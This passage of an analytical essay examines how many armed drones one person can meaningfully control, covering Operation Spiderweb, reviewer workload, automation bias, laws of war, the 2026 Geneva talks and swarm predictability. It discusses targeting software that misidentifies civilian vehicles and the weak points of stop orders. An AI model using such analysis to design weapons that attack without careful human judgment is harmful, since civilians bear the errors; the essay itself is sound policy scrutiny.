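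The account of Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the security service, fits this. In Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), he says the service's best operators arrived at five in the morning and handed over their phones. Each was assigned a specific aircraft to attack and given a model of the terrain and a route.

CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that the pilots steered over Russian mobile networks, which delay commands, while an open-source autopilot kept each drone steady. CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped with aiming, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone struck autonomously.

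Spiderweb showed that a mass attack doesn't require machines to choose targets. It used more than a hundred drones, and people chose which aircraft to attack before launch. But the conditions were unusually good. The target bombers were parked, the planners had 18 months, and the enemy's phone network carried the video. Giving every drone a pilot fails when an army has too few skilled pilots or too little radio capacity for all the video.

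Fixing targets in advance fails when the targets move or the information goes out of date. A civilian bus may have parked beside a target since the planners last looked. Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence once communications start to fail.

It also matters whether people fix a particular target or only a type. Malyuk's pilots each knew which plane to attack. Russia's V2U drones coordinate by wing colours that show each drone's place in a queue, according to *Stronger together*. A red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target, but if it loses sight of the red one, it may attack out of turn and draw the others after it. People can rank types of target beforehand, but software still has to decide which object on the ground belongs to which type.

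### Several people, one fleet

An army can have a few people share a fleet of drones instead of giving each drone a pilot. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reports a test of this approach at Brigham Young University with simulated bomb-disposal robots. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, including nine married couples. In the simpler version, with six robots, individuals found an average of five bombs in 20 minutes, while pairs found about seven. In a harder version with 14 robots, individuals found 28 mines and pairs found about 30.

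The second person added much less than the first, which Whetten and colleagues attribute mainly to the task. There were only five buildings to search, and most of the mines lay near the entrances. The easy mines soon ran out, so a pair doing twice as much work couldn't find twice as many.

The pairs did gain spare attention. In the simpler version, each member ran 2.2 robots on average, while people working alone ran 3.5. In the harder version, the pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt less time pressure. For an army that wants people to judge targets carefully, that spare attention may matter more than finding a few extra mines. Pairs in which one person concentrated on mines also found more of them, though this may be because good teams were more likely to specialise.

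Sharing control can also cause problems. In that experiment, robots obeyed whichever order came last, so teammates could cancel each other's commands. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) used the same rule with eight real robots and left people to settle conflicts by talking. Its 28 participants worked in pairs to move two objects into place. With fixed roles, one person told the robots where to carry each object, and the other then moved individual robots to position it precisely. The first person had so little to do that they lost awareness of the task.

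When the pairs could divide the work freely, the two people were more evenly involved, but the first person's workload rose. The rankings imply that 13 of the 14 people in that role found the free arrangement more mentally demanding. That arrangement also gave people more ways to control the robots, which may account for some of the extra work. Nobody in the study worked alone, so the study can't show whether two people do better than one.

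Passing a drone between operators also creates a gap in awareness while the incoming operator works out what is going on, according to Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem*. A shared fleet therefore works best when each person keeps the same drones or area, and it fails when events move faster than teammates can talk.

### Making the drones wait

One operator can also deal with several targets in turn. *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Hambling, 2025) describes Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering. Like the Defence Ministry's supply system, it lets one operator send drones to areas on a map and switch between them. In an attack, the drones circle until the operator has picked their targets. Sine claims that Pasika is three to five times as efficient as ordinary methods, but does not define efficiency.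 A Ukrainian National Guard operator told The Economist that the system had stopped massed assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones.

Drones that wait for the operator to choose their targets use up their batteries and give the enemy time to react. If each choice takes a minute, the last of ten drones circles for nine minutes before the operator gets to it. The operator can recover some of the surprise by choosing all ten targets first and then releasing the drones together, but only if the targets stay put. Staggering the choices therefore fails against vehicles that soon drive out of sight, and wherever defenders can easily shoot down circling drones.

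### Sixty drones, three ways to staff them

Suppose an army wants to attack 60 separate targets with 60 drones. One person needs 20 minutes to prepare each drone, as in Swarmer's 2024 demonstration, so a crew of 20 can prepare them all in an hour. Choosing a target takes a minute, and the drones can circle for ten minutes. Software flies the drones unless each one has a pilot.

| Arrangement | People giving orders | Total staff | Targets per person | Time to choose all 60 |
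|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | 60 | 80 | 1 | 1 minute |
| Six operators and a coordinator | 7 | 27 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| One commander | 1 | 21 | 60 | 60 minutes |

Replacing 60 pilots with a team of seven reduces the staff by 53. Replacing the team with one commander reduces it by only six more, and that commander can choose just ten targets before the drones have to stop circling. The other 50 drones must then return or select their own targets, unless the commander spends only ten seconds on each target.

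Team members also have to talk to each other. If that takes a fifth of their time, ten choices take 12.5 minutes, and the army needs eight operators instead of six to finish within ten minutes. Total staff rises to 29, still far below 80.

These numbers are invented, and a target might need much more than a minute. But the preparation crew stays the same size whoever gives the orders, so going from a small team to one person saves relatively little, and most of the saving comes from automating the flying. The small team fails if all 60 targets appear at once and vanish within a couple of minutes, or if the link drops before the operators have chosen.

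### What Europe tried in 2026

Most European trials in 2026 involved numbers of drones that a small team could control. The French company Thales began flight trials of a system that will first be used to let one operator control seven drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In August, the Russian state outlet Vesti, citing The Times, reported that at least six European defence companies had successfully tested having one person control 18 drones. At that ratio, four operators could control the 60 drones in the example.

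This is an improvement on British Army trials four years earlier, in which one pilot controlled either four or six drones, according to DroneDJ (2022). The number one person can control still depends on the aircraft and the job. In June 2026 the Israeli company Aeronautics demonstrated one operator controlling four larger aircraft, each at a different stage of its mission, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

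Vesti doesn't specify what the 18 drones did or who chose their targets, so its account isn't evidence of how many engagement decisions one person can handle. Airbus (2026), which demonstrated a group of drones at a European air show in July, bases its case on the work of steering each aircraft, controlling its payload and watching its screen. That is a good argument for automating those tasks, but not for letting software choose targets.

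### What if the enemy drops human checks?

Advocates of autonomy can accept all of this and still argue that competition will force armies to let machines decide. An enemy that doesn't wait for human approval can strike first, and an army that insists on approval may lose. Fear of falling behind is widespread. In December 2025 the New York Times editorial board warned that the United States was losing ground to China and Russia in cheap autonomous swarms, according to DroneXL (2025).

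Relying on people also becomes harder as a war goes on, because crews get killed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests* reports that Ukraine has made Russian drone crews priority targets. If skill matters as much as Matlack and Gill's experts think, a five-week course won't replace the experience lost when crews die. Small teams of experienced operators may therefore be impossible to maintain at the front, even if they look feasible in planning.

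The danger to crews is a strong reason to keep fewer people near the front, but software that flies the drones already makes that possible. Drake argues that one operator with many drones can work from a protected position. The Spiderweb pilots were in Ukraine, more than 4,000 kilometres from one of the airfields they attacked.

Speed is a better argument for machine-chosen targets. Human approval causes no delay if the operator can see the target early and decide while the drone is still on its way. The delay matters most when a target appears only in the last seconds, or when a defender has to stop incoming drones that are almost overhead. Being faster is of limited use if the software often attacks decoys. If both sides drop human checks, neither gains a lasting advantage from it, and both make more mistakes. But an army that keeps these checks can be at a disadvantage if its enemy has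 already dropped them, as Russia seems to have done with at least some of its V2Us.

The case for letting software choose targets is strongest when the targets appear only after launch, move before anyone can consider them, and are in places where the drones have no working link to an operator. The army then has to let the software choose or leave those targets alone. The limit on how many drones one operator can control has little effect on this choice, because an army with a separate pilot for each of 60 drones would still face it if the pilots lost their links.

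## Can one person judge every use of force?

With a group command, an operator can send out a hundred drones to search a town in about the time it takes to send out ten. But the command doesn't shorten the time a person needs to look at a picture of a truck and decide whether to destroy it. Adding vehicles makes steering harder, while the difficulty of judging targets grows with the number of possible targets the vehicles find and the time a person needs for each.

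### A queue of possible targets

If a swarm finds four possible targets a minute and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, every minute brings two minutes of work. After ten minutes, 20 possible targets are waiting. A truck that the swarm has just found will wait another ten minutes for a decision, and by then it may have driven into a village.

Two reviewers can handle four targets a minute only if the targets appear at regular intervals and no review runs long. They have no spare time, so if six targets appear in one minute, they can't clear the backlog while new ones keep arriving at four a minute. With three reviewers, each is busy about 67% of the time. Performance fell above 70% in several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. If targets appear at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 13 seconds with three reviewers and under three seconds with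 four.

The number of drones affects reviewers' workload only through the number of possible targets the drones find. If each drone finds one every five minutes, 20 drones produce four a minute. A hundred drones would produce 20 a minute, and the army would need 15 reviewers to keep the workload at 67%. But a hundred drones over empty steppe might find nothing all afternoon, while five over a busy road could find more than one reviewer can handle.

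False alarms take up a reviewer's time too. In the wildfire simulations by Sautenkov and colleagues, 43% of the pictures from a typical mission showed no fire. If an army sets its software to miss as few tanks as possible, the software will probably send the reviewer more false alarms, such as pictures of tractors.

### What each shortcut costs

One reviewer could keep up by deciding in 15 seconds, or in about ten to leave some slack. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in a field, but it is not enough to watch who gets out of a van or ask another unit whether it knows the vehicle. Better displays might help. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want highly autonomous systems to show the reasons for each decision and the software's confidence in it, and they cite research in which such explanations led to faster decisions. But a hurried reviewer may read the explanation and barely look at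 the target.

The reviewer could also approve targets in batches. This saves work when the targets share the facts that matter, as ten tanks in one column do. But if ten vehicles are on ten different streets, the reviewer has to judge each one separately, even if they all appear on one screen. If the software is right about 95% of its proposals and its mistakes are independent, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on the batch has an average of three seconds to check each target.

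Approving a type of target and an area gets rid of the queue. The commander might allow attacks on any tank inside a box on the map for the next hour. The Swedish drone that Amir describes, which picked its own target with the help of a human-drawn map, is a small example. Nobody checks the individual target, so avoiding mistakes depends on how well the software recognizes targets and how well the commander knows what else is in the box. A cap on the number of attacks would limit the damage from recognition errors. A swarm with permission for three attacks could destroy three tractors it mistook for tanks, but it would need new approval before a fourth attack.

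The last option is a veto, in which the software announces a strike and goes ahead unless a person objects within, say, 30 seconds. A reviewer with plenty of time can stop the same attacks under a veto as under an approval rule, but the two rules differ when the reviewer falls behind. Suppose four possible targets appear each minute and one person can examine only two. Under an approval rule, the other two wait and some escape, while under a veto the swarm attacks them before anyone has finished looking, which comes to 120 unexamined attacks an hour. A broken radio link has a similar effect because it stops the reviewer from sending either approvals or vetoes.

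Vetoes help people keep up. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, delays reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control, but they reduced it least when the planning aid fired unless the operator objected. Only three people used that aid, however, and the calculation measured how long aircraft waited, not whether the operators would have stopped a wrong strike.

### One button and five drones

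Auterion's demonstration on a Maryland farm is a good test of how to count decisions. An operator marked five spots on one tank, then pressed one button to send five drones at it. According to InternetUA's version of Bloomberg's August 2026 article, each drone locked on to its own patch of pixels and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones hit the side of the tank one after another.

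The operator made one engagement decision because there was only one target. The five marks determined where the drones would hit the tank, which may decide whether it survives but has little bearing on whether anyone should attack it. An operator with one large missile would have had to make the same decision.

That single decision had to cover five explosions. If the first drone had disabled a real tank and the crew had climbed out to surrender, a pilot flying the second drone could have turned away. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, the drones would cover the last 200 metres in ten seconds. Even with a working abort button, an operator would have little time to notice the crew and call off the remaining drones.

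The operator could use exactly the same gestures to attack five separate vehicles:

| What the operator does | Marks | Button presses | Engagement decisions | Time at 30 seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks five points on one tank | 5 | 1 | 1, by the operator | 30 seconds |
| Marks one point on each of five vehicles | 5 | 1 | 5, by the operator | 2.5 minutes |
| Draws a box and allows attacks on any tank; the swarm finds five | 1 box | 1 | 5, by software | None |

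One of five vehicles might be an ambulance, and an operator could check the other four carefully and still miss it. By the time the operator finished checking the fifth vehicle, their view of the first would be two minutes old. A hurried operator could mark all five in a few seconds, and the record of the marks and the button press would look much the same as the record for the single tank.

Auterion also used a swarm to attack separate targets in the January test at Camp Blanding, where one operator commanded three drones against three mock tanks. In its press release, Auterion (2026) says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, while the software handled navigation, spacing and the final approach. The company says this validated a "1:N operator-to-target kill ratio". This ratio counts how many targets each operator destroys, so it would be just as high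 if the operator had approved the strikes without looking at the targets. The test also required little judgement from the operator, because the targets were inflatable tanks on a military range.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told Bloomberg that a human commander currently always checks a target the AI has found before a drone may strike it. He said drones with the company's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment. The drones attacked singly, so even if a commander checked every target carefully, these strikes don't show what happens when one person has many targets to check at once. The technology can already carry out the whole process without a person, and Meier considers it a political decision whether to use it that way.

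### When the software is usually right

A reviewer's approval is a useful check only if the reviewer rejects bad proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, makes such rejections less likely.

In June 2026, commanders in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials rejected targets that their drones had wrongly proposed. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the software had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which it learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

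This trial is a strong argument against having people approve only a type of target and an area. The software misidentified civilian pickups and proposed them as targets even though they were outside the area. Without the commanders, only a separate program that enforced the area's boundary could have saved the pickups. The trial is weaker evidence that people resist bad advice, because a civilian pickup outside the boundary is one of the easier mistakes to catch, and commanders in a trial know they are testing the software.

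It is also unclear what the drones would have done if a commander had not responded. The official described the commanders as "on the loop" and said that the drones could find and attack a target autonomously, but that a commander confirmed the choice. If the drones waited for confirmation, the commanders were in the loop, not on it. If silence counted as confirmation, an overloaded commander would have let attacks through unexamined.

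The commanders in June did better than the operators in the simulation that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe. Those operators attacked more wrong targets once they were used to software that was usually right. If reliable software makes reviewers less alert, improving it doesn't always reduce wrong attacks. For example, if a reviewer sees 240 proposals in an hour, 10% are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, two or three wrong attacks go ahead. If the software improves until only 2% of its proposals are wrong, but the reviewer now sees so few mistakes that they catch only half, two or three wrong attacks still go ahead. These rates are invented, and if the reviewer stayed alert, wrong attacks would fall in proportion to the software's mistakes. But an army that tests the software without the reviewer would miss the problem.

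### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of war has three main rules for attacks. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions include a duty to do everything feasible to verify that any target is a military one. Sari (2026), a law professor, writes in the working paper *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this duty comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and is also recognised as customary law.

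Some of these rules apply to each target and others to each attack. An attacker must verify every target, so an attack on five vehicles requires five verifications, even if one press of a button releases the drones. Proportionality applies to the attack as a whole, which is simple enough to identify when five drones strike one tank, but harder when a swarm spends an hour hunting rocket launchers in a valley. If the whole hour counts as one attack, a commander might weigh the deaths in one farmhouse against the advantage of destroying 20 launchers across the valley. If each strike counts separately, the one beside the farmhouse might be clearly excessive.

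Lawyers also disagree about when the attacker must verify that targets are lawful. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launching an autonomous weapon. In the valley, the operator would need to know enough beforehand about the launchers, and about everything that resembles them, to be confident that whatever the swarm selected would be a lawful target.

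Sari argues that nobody can complete verification at launch if the software has not yet chosen a particular vehicle. Sari divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object legally counts as a military target, and establishing which object the attack will hit. An operator can do some of this in advance, for example by deciding that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets. But the duty applies to the actual vehicle and continues until somebody or something has identified it. The proportionality judgment must also wait, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target without knowing where it is.

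Sari's account of the duty seems right, because a description of a launcher can't establish that the vehicle beside the farmhouse is one. That doesn't mean a person must look at every picture. Sari's paper examines how people and machines might divide the duty, and the law requires only what is feasible. But infeasibility can't be a complete excuse. An army that gives one reviewer four possible targets a minute has chosen to make careful checks impossible, when it could have assigned three reviewers or sent fewer drones.

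The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, records the ICRC's position that people must control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", which need not mean direct control of the weapon itself. The ICRC doesn't demand that a person steer or approve every weapon. For a swarm, control could mean a small area, a short time limit and few attacks.

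The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two firm limits on top of existing law. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and purely civilian by the afternoon, but a tank is very unlikely to become civilian in that time.

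The white pickups show why the second limit would be useful. A pickup is a military target only because of how someone uses it or where it is, so under the ICRC's rule an army could not have let software hunt for pickups. Under the first limit, software could not pick out soldiers in a trench for attack, but an operator still could. The second limit would also rule out autonomous attacks on many vehicles that enemies use, some of which would be lawful targets.

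### Where American policy draws the line

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or require a person to approve each target. A commander could therefore judge every vehicle in a town individually, but switch on a ship's missile defences and let them fire at whatever comes in.

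The directive, which Sari quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Auterion's five drones fit the semi-autonomous definition when they attack one marked tank, and would still fit it if the operator marked five. A swarm that searches a set area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous.

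That distinction is useful in law, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone judged the targets. An operator who marks five vehicles has selected them, whether it took five seconds or two and a half minutes of study.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of experts, proposed that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make autonomously. It also proposed that states ensure the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a person, "including through real-time machine learning". That could have restricted the "in-field learning" that the Pentagon requested for Swarm Forge, if the software changed the types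 of target by itself. The draft also asked states to reduce automation bias as much as possible, but did not explain how.

The limit on the number of attacks matters most for a swarm, because limits on area and time alone could still allow thirty attacks. By the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair's revised wording no longer included the limit on number. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those who asked to restore it.

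Governments at that session disagreed about how closely people must supervise a weapon once it is in use. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout the operation, citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Israel thought people could exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Canada similarly accepted direct or indirect control, before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that "indirect" control could become merely procedural, and wanted a human decision based on the circumstances of each attack.

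Singapore's example is convincing for a ship under missile attack, where nearly everything that approaches at high speed is a weapon, but much less so for a swarm searching for vehicles to attack near a town, where the drones can often circle while someone checks the target again. A rule loose enough for the ship would give people in the town little protection.

The group also had to define which weapons it was discussing. In another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair distinguishes a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers have identified, from a class of targets from which the system itself chooses. This is close to the American line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. But the American definition of semi-autonomous depends on what a weapon is intended to do, whereas the chair said the test is what a system can do. Drones that could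 find their own targets might therefore count as autonomous weapons under the UN definition even when an operator marks every tank. They would then fall under whatever rules states adopt, though the definition alone would not ban them.

The group adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text no longer mentions ethical considerations or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those requirements would have mattered for a swarm, because a commander who approves a type of target and an area must be able to predict what the software will attack.

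Turkey would accept the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia considers human control important but thinks each state should decide its form. China, whose definition of an unacceptable weapon would cover almost no swarm, welcomed the report and wanted consensus on the next step.

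The next step came at a conference in November. Support for a treaty was broad by then. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters in its title, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) puts it at around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

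*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account published by an advocacy group, describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

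States agreed to finish that work by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Existing law still applies to every attack. Each army decides, within that law, how many possible targets to send to one reviewer and how long that person has for each.

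## Does commanding the swarm as a whole keep it a tool?

A person who commands a swarm as a group deliberately gives up control of the individual drones. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) expected "human command at the mission level", with the vehicles handling more of the details. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite Scharre among those who think better technology, training and ways of operating could solve many of the problems swarms raise.

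Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, is less confident, partly because only the individual drones physically exist. A commander directs the swarm by switching the drones to a different set of rules, changing a setting in their current rules, steering one drone that the others react to, or adding something artificial to their surroundings, such as a virtual predator to avoid. Each of these affects the group's behaviour indirectly.

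Indirect control can still be good control. A robot lawnmower passes all four tests of tool-like authority, even though its owner controls it mainly through a wire around the lawn. Whether a swarm passes them depends largely on its job.

### Three swarms, four tests

Suppose one commander has 20 drones and a working radio link, and could give them any of three jobs.

| Test | Map a town | Attack five marked trucks | Attack any tank in an area |
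|---|---|---|---|
| People set the purpose | Yes | Yes, for each truck | Only in general terms |
| They can foresee the result | Well enough | Yes, if the drones keep track of the right trucks | Only if they know what else is in the area |
| They can stop it in time | Usually | Until the last few seconds | Often not |
| They answer for it | Yes | Yes | Formally, though perhaps nobody understood the risk |

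The mapping swarm is the most like a lawnmower. The commander draws a box around the town and asks for pictures of every street within 20 minutes. Nobody can predict which drone will be over the market at ten past nine, but the task doesn't require it. If the swarm misses a street, the map will have a gap, and the commander can send a drone back. If the link fails, the drones can land or fly home, and the army loses some pictures and perhaps a few drones.

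Even this swarm can do harm. Verbruggen warns that an unarmed swarm might stray into another country's airspace, where people on the ground probably couldn't tell it was unarmed and might take it for an attack. The swarm's pictures may also guide later strikes. If the software labels a school bus as an army lorry and an officer orders a strike on it the next day, the error will have contributed to the deaths, although the officer had a day to check the label.

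In the second case, the commander marks five trucks on a screen and orders the swarm to destroy them. The software decides which drone attacks which truck, and from what direction. The commander has already made all five engagement decisions, so the main danger is that a drone loses its truck and locks on to a similar one. This is more likely when one drone takes over from another, for example after a crash, because the replacement has to find the same truck from a different angle, perhaps in a line of identical trucks.

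The commander's decisions also go out of date. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers nine kilometres in ten minutes. It might be alone on a road when the commander marks it and next to a clinic when the drone arrives. The swarm is a tool only while the commander's information about each truck is roughly accurate. It might stay accurate for an hour if the truck is parked in a field, and for half a minute if it is driving into a town.

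In the third case, the commander gives the swarm four square kilometres, one hour, and permission to attack any tank. People have set the purpose, but software decides which objects it applies to. The commander can make a rough estimate of the mistakes:

expected wrong attacks = civilian vehicles in the area × chance of mistaking each one for a tank

If the swarm has a 1% chance of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle and there are five tractors in the area, it will make one wrong attack in every 20 missions on average. If there are 200 cars, lorries and tractors, it will average two wrong attacks per mission. The same software with the same order could therefore pass the test of foresight in a desert and fail it badly at the edge of a town. The commander needs to know both the software and the area, and the arrival of a column of refugees could change the result within the hour.

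The third swarm is also harder to stop. The commander knows which five places to watch when the targets are marked trucks, but in the tank hunt may not learn where the next attack will be until a drone has already begun it.

### The comparison with a battalion

Military commanders have always left some firing decisions to their subordinates. When a battalion commander orders several hundred soldiers to take a bridge, junior officers, sergeants and soldiers work out most of the details. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli place the swarm in this chain of command. Senior officers set the aims of a campaign, others turn those aims into tasks, study targets and choose weapons, and the forces on the spot carry out the plan. A swarm would take over only at this last stage, working out the local movements needed for its task.

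Some argue that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the person who launches the weapon. An analyst who proposes one target and leaves out another has already narrowed the commander's choice. Militaries are used to limiting what a unit may do without directing its every move. American fighter pilots, for example, search for targets inside an assigned box. A commander can similarly give a swarm an area, a time limit, a type of target and a maximum number of weapons.

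However, soldiers understand what an order is for. If they have orders to stop every vehicle at a bridge and an ambulance arrives with a dying child, they can let it through without a special rule, but a swarm needs one. Soldiers can also refuse orders. Engineers can program a swarm to refuse some attacks, such as any within 200 metres of a hospital, but the drones will refuse only for reasons that somebody thought of. The hospital rule fails if the hospital moved into a school last week and nobody updated the map. Finally, soldiers have a reason to be careful because a court can punish them, whereas punishing a drone would achieve nothing.

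Supporters of swarms can reply that an artillery shell is plainly a tool, even though it can't understand, refuse or stand trial either. But gunners can rely on a shell because it only flies to a place that a person has chosen and explodes. Verbruggen argues against treating a swarm as a munition, because it can do far more after launch and its members react to one another, so people also need some control after launch.

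The tank-hunting swarm fits neither comparison, because it decides more than a shell does but understands less than a soldier. The swarm that attacks marked trucks is close to a set of guided shells, and the mapping swarm needs little understanding because most of its mistakes do little harm. The comparison with a battalion is therefore most needed for the tank-hunting swarm, but it is also least convincing there.

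It also matters who writes the limits. Verbruggen draws on Scharre's comparison of two American air-defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, which protects ships, write rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of Patriot, which protects sites on land, choose from modes that its makers programmed. On this view, Aegis carries out the commander's intentions, while Patriot carries out those of its designers and testers. A swarm with a fixed menu of tactics is more like Patriot, because its commander chooses when to order "secure the street" but its designers decided what that means.

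### Group behaviour nobody intended

Every drone can follow its rules correctly while the swarm does something nobody wanted. At Fort Campbell, vehicles that launched together blocked one another, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

A similar chain of reactions could be deadly in an armed swarm. Suppose each drone flies towards any neighbour that reports a tank, and one drone misidentifies a bus as a tank. Its report draws in five others. Two of them view the bus from the same bad angle and make the same error, and their reports draw in the rest. Each drone has followed a sensible rule, but the swarm's confidence has grown without any better evidence.

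Verbruggen explains that testing whether a single drone follows its rules doesn't verify what the group will do. Mathematical models of a whole swarm often fail in practice because signals arrive at different times, no drone knows the whole group's state, and engineers add randomness so that the drones don't all do the same thing at once.

The number of possible situations also grows very quickly as drones are added. If each drone can be in any of ten states, ten drones have ten billion combinations, and 20 drones have a hundred billion billion. A computer checking a million combinations a second would take under three hours to check the first set and about three million years to check the second. Drones that are far apart seldom affect each other, so engineers don't need to check every combination, but they still have to rely on samples, which can miss rare faults. A swarm that goes badly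 wrong on one mission in a hundred would complete 30 test missions without such a failure about 74% of the time.

The experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted disagreed about whether such group behaviour is inherently unpredictable, and some thought that good design and modelling could control it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that a swarm that chooses from a library of programmed behaviours is easier to predict than one whose drones work out together how to carry out a broad command, but may cope badly with situations the library doesn't cover. They ranked the designs by judgement and didn't measure how often any swarm surprised its operators. They also report that many developers are worried about military use of the less predictable kind.

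These assessments are partly out of date. In 2019 Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were a few decades away, but Ukrainian units were using small ones within five years. Their use suggests that testing can make a group of three drones good enough for combat. It is much weaker evidence that testing can do the same for a hundred drones, which can affect one another in many more ways.

### One mistake, a hundred copies

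A hundred drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake, unlike a hundred soldiers, whose mistakes will tend to differ. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) recounts an experiment in which software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software looked for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so every copy of it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

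Suppose each drone in a swarm of a hundred has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing on a mission. If the errors are independent, the swarm will make one wrong attack per mission on average, and the chance of ten or more in one mission is less than one in a million. Now suppose the drones instead share a fault that makes all of them attack the wrong thing in 1% of missions and none of them in the rest. The average is still one wrong attack per mission, so a test report that gave only the average would make the two swarms look equally safe.

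Using recognition software from several makers could reduce the risk, though not if they all trained it on the same pictures. A limit on the number of attacks is more dependable because it works whatever the fault is. But if the swarm as a whole has permission for three attacks and jamming stops the drones from communicating, they can't keep a shared count. It would be safer to give three particular drones permission for one attack each before launch, because that limit works without radio. However, those three drones may be in the wrong place when a target appears.

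A boundary similarly depends on how accurately the drones can locate themselves. If their positions could be off by 50 metres, the software has to turn them back 50 metres before the boundary. In a box one kilometre square, that leaves a square 900 metres on each side, or 81% of the area. A time limit is simpler, because a drone needs only a clock to keep to it.

In the Swarm Forge trial, drones proposed civilian pickups outside the permitted area. Human commanders rejected the proposals, so the trial didn't show whether software could enforce a boundary.

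### Getting a stop order through

To stop an attack, the commander has to notice a problem, decide what to do, and get an order to the drones, which then have to turn away. Meanwhile, each drone keeps flying:

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to decide + radio delay + time to turn)

If these take five, three, one and one seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in the ten seconds total. That is the entire final approach in Auterion's five-drone demonstration.

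A commander may take much longer than five seconds to notice a problem, because a summary can hide it, as one did in the simulation by Tuzov and colleagues. Verbruggen suggests letting operators simulate a command before they send it, which might prevent a mistake, and having the system log its decisions for later review, which might explain one. Neither helps a commander notice a mistake while it is happening.

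The order itself can also be late. At Fort Campbell, the commander once needed several minutes to send a recall order, even though nobody was jamming the link.

Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission if a swarm starts behaving dangerously. A command that depends on the drones agreeing with each other can backfire if it is badly timed. For example, repeatedly ordering a partly scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further. Each drone should therefore obey a stop order without needing agreement from the others. Even then, a hundred drones flying home at the same time could get in one another's way.

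If no order can get through, the drones need instructions they received earlier. They can return automatically, as "disabled" drones did at Fort Campbell, or freeze when the data links fail, as they do in the civilian system built by Audronis and Abramovitz. These examples show that automatic responses can work on a test site, but not that an armed drone could find its way home through jamming, or that its own side would want it back with a live bomb. The aircraft in DARPA's CODE program instead carried on with the mission when they lost contact.

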